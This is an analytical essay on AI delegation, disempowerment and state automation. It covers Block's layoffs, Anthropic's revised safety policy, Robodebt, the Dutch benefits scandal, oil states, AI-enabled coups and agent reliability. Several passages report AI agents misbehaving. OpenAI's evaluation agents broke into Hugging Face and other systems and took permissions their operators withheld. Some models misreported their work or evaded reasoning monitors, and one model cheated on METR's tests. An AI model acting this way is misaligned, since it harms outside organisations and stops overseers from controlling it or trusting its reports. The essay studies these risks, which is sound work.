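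Delegation can weaken workers even when they welcome it. If all 200 handlers gladly passed their routine claims to agents, they could say in a survey that they liked the agents and still lose their influence over the company.

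## Reports from companies that cut staff, loosened safeguards or held back

A company's actions when caution is expensive are better evidence of its priorities than its managers' survey answers. But companies choose how to explain their actions, and an employer that attributes a layoff to AI may have had other reasons.

### Block's 4,000 layoffs

In February 2026, Block, the payments company that runs Square and Cash App, laid off about 4,000 of its more than 10,000 employees. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI tools let smaller teams do the work and that the business was healthy. By his account, Block resembles the insurer.

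The Decoder's *Block cuts nearly half its workforce as Dorsey credits AI* suggests that Dorsey may be "AI-washing", or using AI to justify cuts the company would have made anyway. Overhiring alone could explain a cut of this size. Dorsey admitted that Block overhired during the pandemic and that he was wrong to build separate structures for Square and Cash App. By one count, Block's workforce grew from 3,900 in December 2019 to 12,500 in December 2022. With roughly 6,000 people left, Block has undone about three-quarters of that growth but is still about 50% larger than in 2019.

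It explains the timing less well, since Block could have made the cut in 2024. Dorsey's target for gross profit per employee would help to separate the two explanations. He wants more than $2 million, compared with about $500,000 between 2019 and 2024. Halving the staff only doubles the figure, so the rest has to come from growth. If Block reaches the target without hiring many people back, AI will be a much more convincing explanation.

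Some of the staff Block laid off returned within weeks, according to LinkedIn posts collected in Hindustan Times' *Jack Dorsey's Block quietly rehires few from 4,000 fired staff*. Block told one designer that his layoff had been a clerical error. A senior technical lead, the only person left on his team, spent much of two days convincing managers that he couldn't do the job alone, and they rehired some of his colleagues. These few posts can't show how common this was, but they suggest that managers made some of the cuts before finding out whether anyone, human or AI, could take over the work.

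Adams (2026) reports in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* that by August, Dorsey was saying Block developed and shipped products faster with nearly half its staff gone, and that other businesses could do the same. Dorsey, the chief executive, was judging his own decision, and speed doesn't measure quality. The software company that He and colleagues studied also doubled its output, while people reviewed a shrinking share of it. PYMNTS's *Dorsey's Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026) describes Buzz, a workspace Block released in July that makes agents easier to trace. Agents join as members, and the system logs every action under the agent's own identity. The logs help people investigate an error, but only once someone has noticed it.

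Block's share price jumped by about 25% after the layoffs, which gives other chief executives a reason to announce AI layoffs whether or not AI can do the work. If enough of them announce layoffs, they could start the spiral of layoffs and lost customers that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model.

Customer support is a better test of delegation, because AI agents there take over conversations that people used to have. Salesforce, which sells business software, replaced about 4,000 support staff, but it also sells AI agents, so it had an unusually strong reason to credit AI. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, handed much of its customer service to AI and then partly returned to human agents. Its return shows that a firm can take work back while there are still experienced people to hire, though it could also just mean that Klarna found a better mix of AI and human agents. Headcounts don't measure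 how either company handled errors. To assess that, researchers would need to know how often customers had to ask again, and how long a wrongly handled case took to reach a person, before and after the change.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0 removed that commitment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released one that was at least as good.

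Anthropic itself named competition as a reason for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued in the policy that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

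This may well be true, but any company in a race could say the same, including one that mainly wanted the revenue. The insurer that would like to keep its claims reviewers but can't charge more than its rivals is in the same position. Whether Anthropic was sincere or self-serving, it gave up a safeguard because others didn't have it.

Besides competition, Anthropic made the change because it had found it hard to establish how dangerous a given model was and because governments had acted slowly. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside the company, thinks such specific commitments were a mistake in the first place. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with openly admitting that it wouldn't keep its promise, but he thinks it broke its word to people who had relied on it and that this will make future agreements between AI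 companies harder.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with published risk reports, which outsiders review, and a roadmap of safety goals. The goals are less binding than the pledge because Anthropic can change them, although it keeps a public archive of old versions. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met one goal almost three months early by building an automated system that finds ways around the company's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. Such work costs money but doesn't require the company to stop, which may be why it survives competition better than a promise to pause.

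### Agents that broke out of their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. The agents were taking part in cybersecurity evaluations, and no customer had deployed them. Several of the models ran with reduced safeguards, and an internal research model was responsible for most of the activity, according to *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026).

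The agents gained administrative control of several of Hugging Face's computing clusters in under 13 hours. They also opened a small number of code repositories and obtained permission to change files, as Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Outside Hugging Face, the agents got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and into a user's account at another service.

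Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked it, and OpenAI got in touch without realising that the agents were its own. On 19 July, OpenAI found that agents had attacked its internal systems and began cancelling the credentials they had used. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that the two attacks were the same incident. Hugging Face had therefore done much of the containment before OpenAI knew its agents had attacked the company.

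OpenAI had warnings before the breach. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour first appeared in OpenAI's research systems more than two months earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents moving through the company's network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue.

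Other tests have gone wrong in similar ways. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that test versions of their models accessed other organisations' platforms online, and OpenAI's agents also accessed government websites without authorisation. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

The insurer's incentive doesn't explain these incidents, because nobody was saving on wages or serving customers. The agents also took permissions that their operators had tried to withhold. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. The breach therefore fits the route to takeover through laboratories better than the route through ordinary firms.

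Commercial haste could still have contributed. After the breach, OpenAI began checking far more of its agents' activity, which added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitored, and it accepted what it called significant costs and delays to its research. Monitoring less had previously saved it these costs. But a company might spend less on monitoring because it is racing a rival or because it hasn't understood what its agents can do, and no public evidence shows that a deadline influenced the decision on 27 June. The reduced safeguards are even weaker evidence of commercial pressure, because researchers often remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, and a laboratory with no competitors would probably have done the same.

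### The pauses that followed

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the first of several pauses. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) on the models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned training run. Under its new rules, staff must stop an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If this rule had applied in June, the evaluation might have ended two weeks before the breach.

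| When | What the company held back | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | The breach, and signs that its next model was dangerously good at hacking |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled, with a successor seven weeks later | The model didn't reliably stay within its authority |
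| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

Over the summer, Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training environments. It temporarily suspended part of the testing that gave its models internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

These pauses are evidence against the idea that commercial pressure always prevails. OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for business customers when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished product. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which customers want, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

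However, OpenAI's pauses were short and followed failures that outsiders could see. Both facts are compatible with strong commercial pressure, since a company that has broken into somebody else's systems also has a business reason to look careful. During the September pause, OpenAI cut its training systems off from the internet and had teams of agents try to escape from them. The agents found flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this.

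OpenAI was unhappy with how GPT-6.1 Astra stayed within its authority and how it described its work to users, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's stock market debut. In safety documentation quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

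That comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 may still be a clear improvement on GPT-6.1, which OpenAI scrapped. But dishonest reporting was one of the two faults OpenAI gave for holding GPT-6.1 back, and GPT-6.2, released seven weeks later, reported less honestly than the model customers already had. The pause delayed a product and probably improved it, but did not solve the underlying problem.

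### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's November decision put off pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. This is stronger evidence of caution because, by the company's own account, no incident forced it. Amodei, its chief executive, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that competition can also reward safety, since talented people choose employers with responsible practices and other companies then copy those practices.

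Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It has paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

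Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay sets Anthropic back. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of it. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. The staff transfers would also be an expensive way to fake one.

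Losing six weeks is minor compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, Anthropic could lose six weeks in a year and still make as much progress as it used to make in about 92 weeks.

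The pressure on Anthropic may also have eased. One of StanislavKrym's commenters observed that OpenAI had already lost about as much time to its own safety problems, and thought Chinese developers were falling behind. If so, the delay is weaker evidence that caution can overcome competition, because Anthropic had less to lose by holding back.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his essay, but this is weak evidence that investors can reward restraint as readily as they rewarded Block's layoffs. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend, and the company had told Axios about the pretraining delay at least six days earlier.

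The companies don't seem to believe they can hold back alone for long. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that no developer would cross until researchers could better understand and monitor AI, and chief executive Sam Altman endorsed the idea, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Amodei wants such limits in law. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to publish a framework on the pace of development by that date, so part of what it dropped in February may return in another form. A company that could easily slow down by itself would have less need for common limits, though rules that bind everyone may also suit the companies already in the lead.

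### The cases nobody hears about

All of these cases became public because something dramatic happened or because a company wanted people to know. Suppose 1,000 firms hand their customer service to AI agents and 100 of them regret it. If journalists report half of the failures and one in a hundred of the successes, they will cover 50 failures and nine successes. About 85% of the stories would then describe a failure, although only 10% of the firms regretted the change.

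Slow staff cuts go unreported. Block made headlines by cutting nearly half its staff at once, but a firm that cut 5% of its jobs every year by not replacing people who left would shrink by half in about 14 years without announcing a layoff. Gradual disempowerment would probably look more like this than like Block's layoffs.

Restraint is also hard to see. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased models might never reach the public. If a company drops a model before outsiders hear of it, nobody will count that as caution. When restraint does become public, the company often benefits from announcing it.

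The number of incidents a company reports depends on how thoroughly it looks for them. OpenAI found unauthorised activity affecting more than 100 organisations because it reviewed its agents' past behaviour after the breach. A developer that never searched its records would have nothing to report and would appear safer.

Researchers could avoid some of this by choosing cases before they know how they end. They could follow every firm that bought AI customer service agents in a particular month, and record its staffing, its complaints and whether it took any work back from them. AI companies could do something similar with alerts. OpenAI's decision to let the evaluation continue on 27 June became public only because a breach followed. Outsiders would need to know how many similar alerts staff had dismissed before, and how often they were right to do so, to judge whether that decision was careless.

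## Government automation and the loss of political influence

Companies can usually avoid disclosing warnings they dismissed, but governments sometimes have to release theirs. A public inquiry into Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, obtained over 958,000 documents. That inquiry and several Dutch ones show in unusual detail what can happen when a state uses computers to police benefits and save money. Their findings are relevant to the political side of gradual disempowerment.

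The argument that automation could cost people their influence over the state has five steps:

1. A government that wants to save money automates its administration.
2. Officials who could use their own judgement drop out of most decisions.
3. People find decisions harder to understand and contest.
4. The state comes to depend less on people's work, taxes and cooperation.
5. It therefore has less reason to do what they want.

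The first and third steps have happened, and the second has happened in part. The last two are predictions, and the history of states that depend on oil revenue is the closest thing to a test of them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* explains why a state's dependence on its people might help them keep political influence. States have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Tax collection works mostly because people pay without being forced. If AI systems did the work and taxes on AI profits funded the government, rulers would lose less by ignoring the public.

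### Robodebt

In 2015, Australia's government approved the budget package that contained Robodebt, expecting it to save A$1.7 billion over five years. According to the inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), officers used to compare tax records with the income people had declared and pick out about 20,000 files a year for review. They contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for details. From September 2016, the new system sent 20,000 notifications a week, and people had to go online and explain any discrepancy themselves.

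If they didn't, or if they simply confirmed their income for the year, the system spread that income evenly over the period and treated the result as their fortnightly earnings. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second, when she claimed benefits. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 every fortnight that year. She would seem to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while unemployed, and would owe money for benefits she had claimed correctly.

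The department that ran the scheme had reason to expect such errors. In 2014 it found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount officers calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

The savings depended on keeping officials out of the process, and came largely from shifting the work of checking to the people the department was accusing. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Some people needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

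In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be lawful. In January 2015, another official there strongly advised against the proposal. In response, the department that wanted the scheme stopped mentioning averaging in its description of the plan but still planned to use it. In March, ministers approved a document that said the way officials assessed income wouldn't change.

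Outside checks failed too. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, examined the scheme in 2017. Officials first withheld the 2014 legal advice from him and then gave him a false account of it. He reported that the scheme's rules reflected the law, and ministers quoted him against their critics for years. Members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but otherwise ignored the rulings, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish them.

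Two court cases in 2019 ended the practice. In the first, the department recalculated the debt as zero to avoid a ruling, but it also asked for the opinion of the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers. He advised in September that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt, and the government stopped relying on averaging alone in November. That was five years after the first internal legal warning and almost three years after newspapers had published many stories about people receiving false demands.

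The government later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.75 billion in debts. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* reports more than 500,000 victims. In June 2026, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above what it had hoped to save.

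Robodebt is only partial evidence for the second step. Officials had lost their part in the decisions, but the state still needed people to deal with the consequences. The online system worked so badly that the department had to take on many temporary staff to answer questions.

Robodebt also complicates the idea that human officials protect the public. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled colleagues who were helping to prepare the proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. Officials in the departments hid a problem that their colleagues had recognised. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that future budget proposals include any legal advice on whether the law would have to change, so that ministers would at least see an objection like the one from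 2014.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019. It stopped their childcare benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes because of a tiny mistake, as Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports. From 2012, the tax office could label a parent a fraudster just for filling in a form incorrectly, and it treated dual nationality as grounds for suspicion, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020).

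Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple who had to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. Their fines grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care. The same article says that courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, while the earlier article gives just over 1,600. Neither figure shows how many of these children would have stayed at home if their parents hadn't been in debt.

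The pressure to save money reached the agencies involved through their budgets. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, explains that ministers cut these budgets believing this would do no harm. Agencies then justified their anti-fraud work with business cases that counted the money they expected to recover. A team that found little fraud would have struggled to justify its cost, so it had a reason to find fraud even where there was none.

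Here too, an insider objected when Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, wrote in a 2017 memo that the office had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her managers set the memo aside. The country's highest administrative court upheld the harsh repayment rules for years and changed its position only in October 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

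The finance ministry mistakenly compensated at least 20,000 parents who weren't victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). At €30,000 each, that would be €600 million. The ministry may have preferred paying quickly to checking carefully, which is understandable after so long a delay. Still, the mistaken payments show how hard it can be to work out afterwards whom a system has wronged.

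### How well the checks worked

Neither government used autonomous AI. Robodebt applied a simple calculation, and the Dutch tax office used software that scored applications for risk, while officials handled the suspicious ones. Decisions can therefore become harder to contest long before a government uses agents. Agents might even help, if the government cared more about making debts accurate than making them large. An agent that could read payslips, telephone employers and ask people about gaps in their work might cheaply do the checks that Australian officers used to do by hand.

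Courts, journalists and voters eventually made a difference in both countries, but they were slow and did not always oppose the harmful policies. The Australian press exposed Robodebt within months, and ministers responded by attacking the people who complained. Voters elected a new government more than two years after averaging had ended, so the election led to the inquiry but did not stop the practice. In the Netherlands, the inquiry blamed politicians and journalists for helping to drive the tough policy, and the administrative courts for ignoring its effects. The Dutch government resigned, but the prime minister's party won the election two months later.

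These cases fit poorly with the theory that states treat their citizens well because they depend on them. Both states mistreated large numbers of citizens for years while relying heavily on their citizens' work and taxes. A state's dependence on its citizens in general doesn't seem to protect a group that is poor, unpopular and easy to replace. But if AI made most people as dispensable as these claimants were, many more of them might find that the remaining protections do little for them.

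### What governments are automating now

The United Arab Emirates has set the most ambitious official target. In April 2026, its government said that within two years AI agents would do half of its work, including making the decisions. The Government of Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* lists lower costs, higher productivity and faster services among the aims. In the same announcement, the government said it would judge ministers and directors general partly by how fast they adopt the technology.

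That gives officials a personal reason to delegate, whether or not an agent does the job better, much as the software company's target gave its engineers a reason to merge unreviewed code. The target is also vague. A ministry with 100 services could reach half by handing agents the 50 simplest, such as renewing permits, and keeping every important decision for people. It could also reach half by handing over 50 that determine who may live or trade in the country.

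The UAE's project to deploy agentic AI in government has no results yet. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026) describes a review in May at which the team was still identifying what the project would require. OECD's *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the plan as a hazard, meaning that it could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't so far.

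Britain has been more cautious about handing over decisions. In January 2025, its government estimated that digitising public services could save £45 billion a year. In a trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, and estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. But the trial measured use of AI rather than delegation to it, and when the Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own use of Copilot, it found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive.

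US federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in their 2024 inventory. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that uses of generative AI at the agencies it examined rose from 32 to 282 in a year. Like the British figures, these counts measure use and don't show how many officials have lost the authority to decide a case.

The motive also differs from the insurer's, because no competitor can take a tax office's customers by offering the same service for less. Governments automate to balance budgets, satisfy ministers or keep up with other countries' armies, and companies that sell AI encourage them. Not all of this is commercial pressure in the usual sense, although a budget cut can weaken human checks in much the same way as competition can.

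### The evidence from oil states

Oil can fund a government without much work or tax from its people. *Gradual Disempowerment* uses states funded this way, called "rentier states", to illustrate what might happen if government revenue came from AI instead. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), a study of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested three reasons. Governments with oil can keep taxes low and spend generously, which reduces demands for a say in how they spend. They can also pay for more police and soldiers. And their countries can grow rich without people moving into the skilled jobs that helped workers elsewhere to organise and press for rights.

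Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this "resource curse" in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Comparing different countries can mislead, because those that depend on oil may have been undemocratic for reasons that predate the oil. Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and found no pattern of countries becoming less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Some of their results pointed towards more democracy.

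In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that this long view hid a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Once governments took over the industry and collected the money themselves, oil did seem to make it harder for authoritarian countries to become democracies.

If they are right, the effect depends on who collects the income. AI profits would go first to private companies, many of them foreign. A country without a major AI developer might collect little from them and still need its taxpayers, while the countries where the developers are based might come to resemble oil states. The result also mainly concerns the survival of dictatorships. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one, so the evidence gives much less reason to expect new income to destroy an established democracy.

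The comparison may still understate the danger, because oil states need people to run ministries, staff hospitals and serve in the army, and AI might eventually do much of that work too. But governments in many democracies attend closely to pensioners, who no longer work and often pay less tax than they used to, because pensioners vote. Votes can evidently protect people who contribute little to the economy. Nobody knows whether they would still do so if nearly everyone were in the pensioners' position and there were no working majority.

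### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the comparison with oil to AI in a series of essays, *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that states and companies invest in people because people produce something in return. A government pays for schools partly because educated workers bring in more tax, and a company trains juniors because it will need experienced staff. If AI could do the work, both would earn more by investing in data centres than in people. Governments and companies would then have less reason to educate people or keep them content, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

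Drago and Laine expect companies first to stop hiring juniors, then to replace more senior staff, and eventually even managers. They propose three remedies: preventing AI catastrophes by technical means, so that governments have no excuse to centralise control of AI; spreading AI that makes ordinary people more productive; and strengthening democratic institutions before people lose their bargaining power.

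The intelligence curse argument explains why leaders would lose one reason to look after people, but leaders have others. Some want to win elections, some fear revolt and some care about the public. Oil states have often paid for free healthcare and schooling even though their rulers could have kept more of the money. The argument is therefore more convincing about people losing leverage than about them becoming poor.

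Taxing AI and sharing the proceeds would address the poverty, but *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that this could shift the problem from the economy to the state. People would depend on payments from a government that no longer needed their taxes. Someone whose entire income came from the state would be worse off than most of Robodebt's victims if an automated system stopped their payments by mistake.

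### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

People who don't pay for the state may still influence it if they work for it. In August 1991, leaders of an attempted coup in Moscow wanted to seize the Russian parliament building, but commanders of elite units balked at storming it, and the coup collapsed within three days. A leader who gives an unlawful order has to worry that subordinates will refuse it, leak it or quietly delay it.

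In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that replacing soldiers and officials with AI could remove the need for their cooperation in a coup. They describe three dangers. A head of state could make AI soldiers and officials loyal to one person instead of the law. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that the government then deploys widely. Or a few people could gain sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

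Replacing officials with AI can make it less likely that anyone will refuse or expose an unlawful order. Suppose the order needs the cooperation of 100 officials, and each has a 2% chance of refusing or exposing it. If they decide independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. If 100 copies of the same AI system do the work, they will probably all respond alike, so the chance may be close to 2%. Real officials don't decide independently. Those who worked on Robodebt had the same superiors and felt the same pressure to find savings, and most of the objections stayed inside the departments.

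AI could also be a better safeguard than people if developers built systems that refused unlawful orders more firmly than many people do, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend. But the refusal would offer little protection if the leader who gave the order could also have the system retrained. Several independent bodies would need to control what the system counted as unlawful, and outsiders would need to be able to check it for hidden loyalties.

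Automating government is one of the clearer ways disempowerment could make an AI takeover easier. Soldiers and officials could refuse orders from a misaligned system trying to control a country, just as they could refuse orders from a would-be dictator. If AI agents already did those jobs, the system would only need to control the agents or persuade them to cooperate. Disempowerment would increase the takeover risk even if the state had automated its forces for noncommercial reasons.

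### Who would hold the power

A successful coup would concentrate power in a few people. So would most versions of the intelligence curse, since somebody would still own the companies and command the state. Davidson doubts that everyone could lose power at once, and this doubt applies especially to governments, whose leaders have the means and the motive to keep control.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how political leaders might lose their influence anyway. They would keep making the formal decisions, but they would rely on AI systems to recommend, write and interpret laws. The laws could become so complicated that nobody could understand them without an AI system's help. Something slightly similar happened with Robodebt, when ministers approved a scheme from a document that didn't mention its central method. But officials trying to please the government had left the method out, and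 no machine gained power as a result.

The ministers could also end averaging as soon as they decided to. They had a legal opinion, written by a person, that they could understand, and the system did not obstruct their decision. If a future government tried to withdraw its agents and failed, because nobody else could run the ministries or because the agents obstructed the withdrawal, that would be much stronger evidence that its leaders had lost power along with everyone else.

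## Liability, insurance and reliability as brakes on delegation

Robodebt cost the Australian government more than it had hoped to save. A company that expects its agents to make expensive mistakes, or expects to compensate the people they harm, has a financial reason to delegate less. Self-interest may therefore slow delegation even if nobody at the company worries about takeover or disempowerment.

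### Small errors add up

If an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the result, it will complete a 20-step task about 82% of the time (0.99^20 ≈ 0.82). The table shows roughly how many steps a task can have before the agent's success rate falls below a given level.

| Success rate per step | Succeeds 50% of the time | Succeeds 80% of the time | Succeeds 99% of the time |
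|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.5% | 138 steps | 44 steps | 2 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |

A firm that only wants a first draft might accept an agent that succeeds half the time. An insurer that lets agents pay claims without review would want a success rate much closer to 99%, and at that rate the agent in the top row can handle only a single step. But halving an agent's error rate doubles the length of task it can handle at any given level of reliability.

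Real failures are less evenly spread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the length of task that an agent can complete with a given probability, measured by how long a human expert would take. The estimates come from a curve fitted to agents' results on over a hundred software tasks, normally with six attempts at each. GPT-5 had an estimated 50% chance of completing a task that would take an expert about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that knows which tasks its agent always gets right can delegate those safely, even if the agent's average success rate is low.

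METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it used. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the same model's 80% horizon at about four hours. The gap is at least fourfold, slightly wider than the table would predict. A cautious firm would probably find a 99% horizon the most useful, but METR doesn't publish one because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

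Even the 50% figures are imprecise. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup, for example by hiding code in its intermediate submissions that revealed what the final tests would check. A firm that tries out an agent before trusting it could be misled by similar cheating and overestimate the agent's reliability.

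### Agents at real work

METR's original tasks also make agents look more dependable than they would be in most jobs. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that a computer can score every task and that few tasks carry a penalty for mistakes. An agent that pays the wrong person on the job can't undo the payment by running the program again.

Figures from inside AI companies are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code to run finished models. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible tasks, and about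 nine minutes at Google.

OpenAI's researchers use agents even though the agents are unreliable. In October, the median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at list prices, 62% more than in September. A user who recognises a failed attempt can discard it and try again, but this takes work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that apparently finished assignments can need substantial correction. Unreliability seems to discourage firms from leaving agents unchecked more than from using them.

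The Remote Labor Index tests a wider range of work, using 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including architecture, video, data analysis and web applications. The median project took a person 11.5 hours, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best success rate rose in less than a year from 2.5% at the index's launch to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, partly because newer models had better tools and larger budgets.

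These results allow a rough estimate of when delegation would save money. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. If it spent the full amount every time, each acceptable result would cost about $950, including failed attempts, compared with an average original cost of $633 per project. The costs would be equal at a success rate of 24%. Most attempts probably cost less than the limit, so agents may already be cheaper for some projects, but the client would also have to pay somebody to check which results were acceptable.

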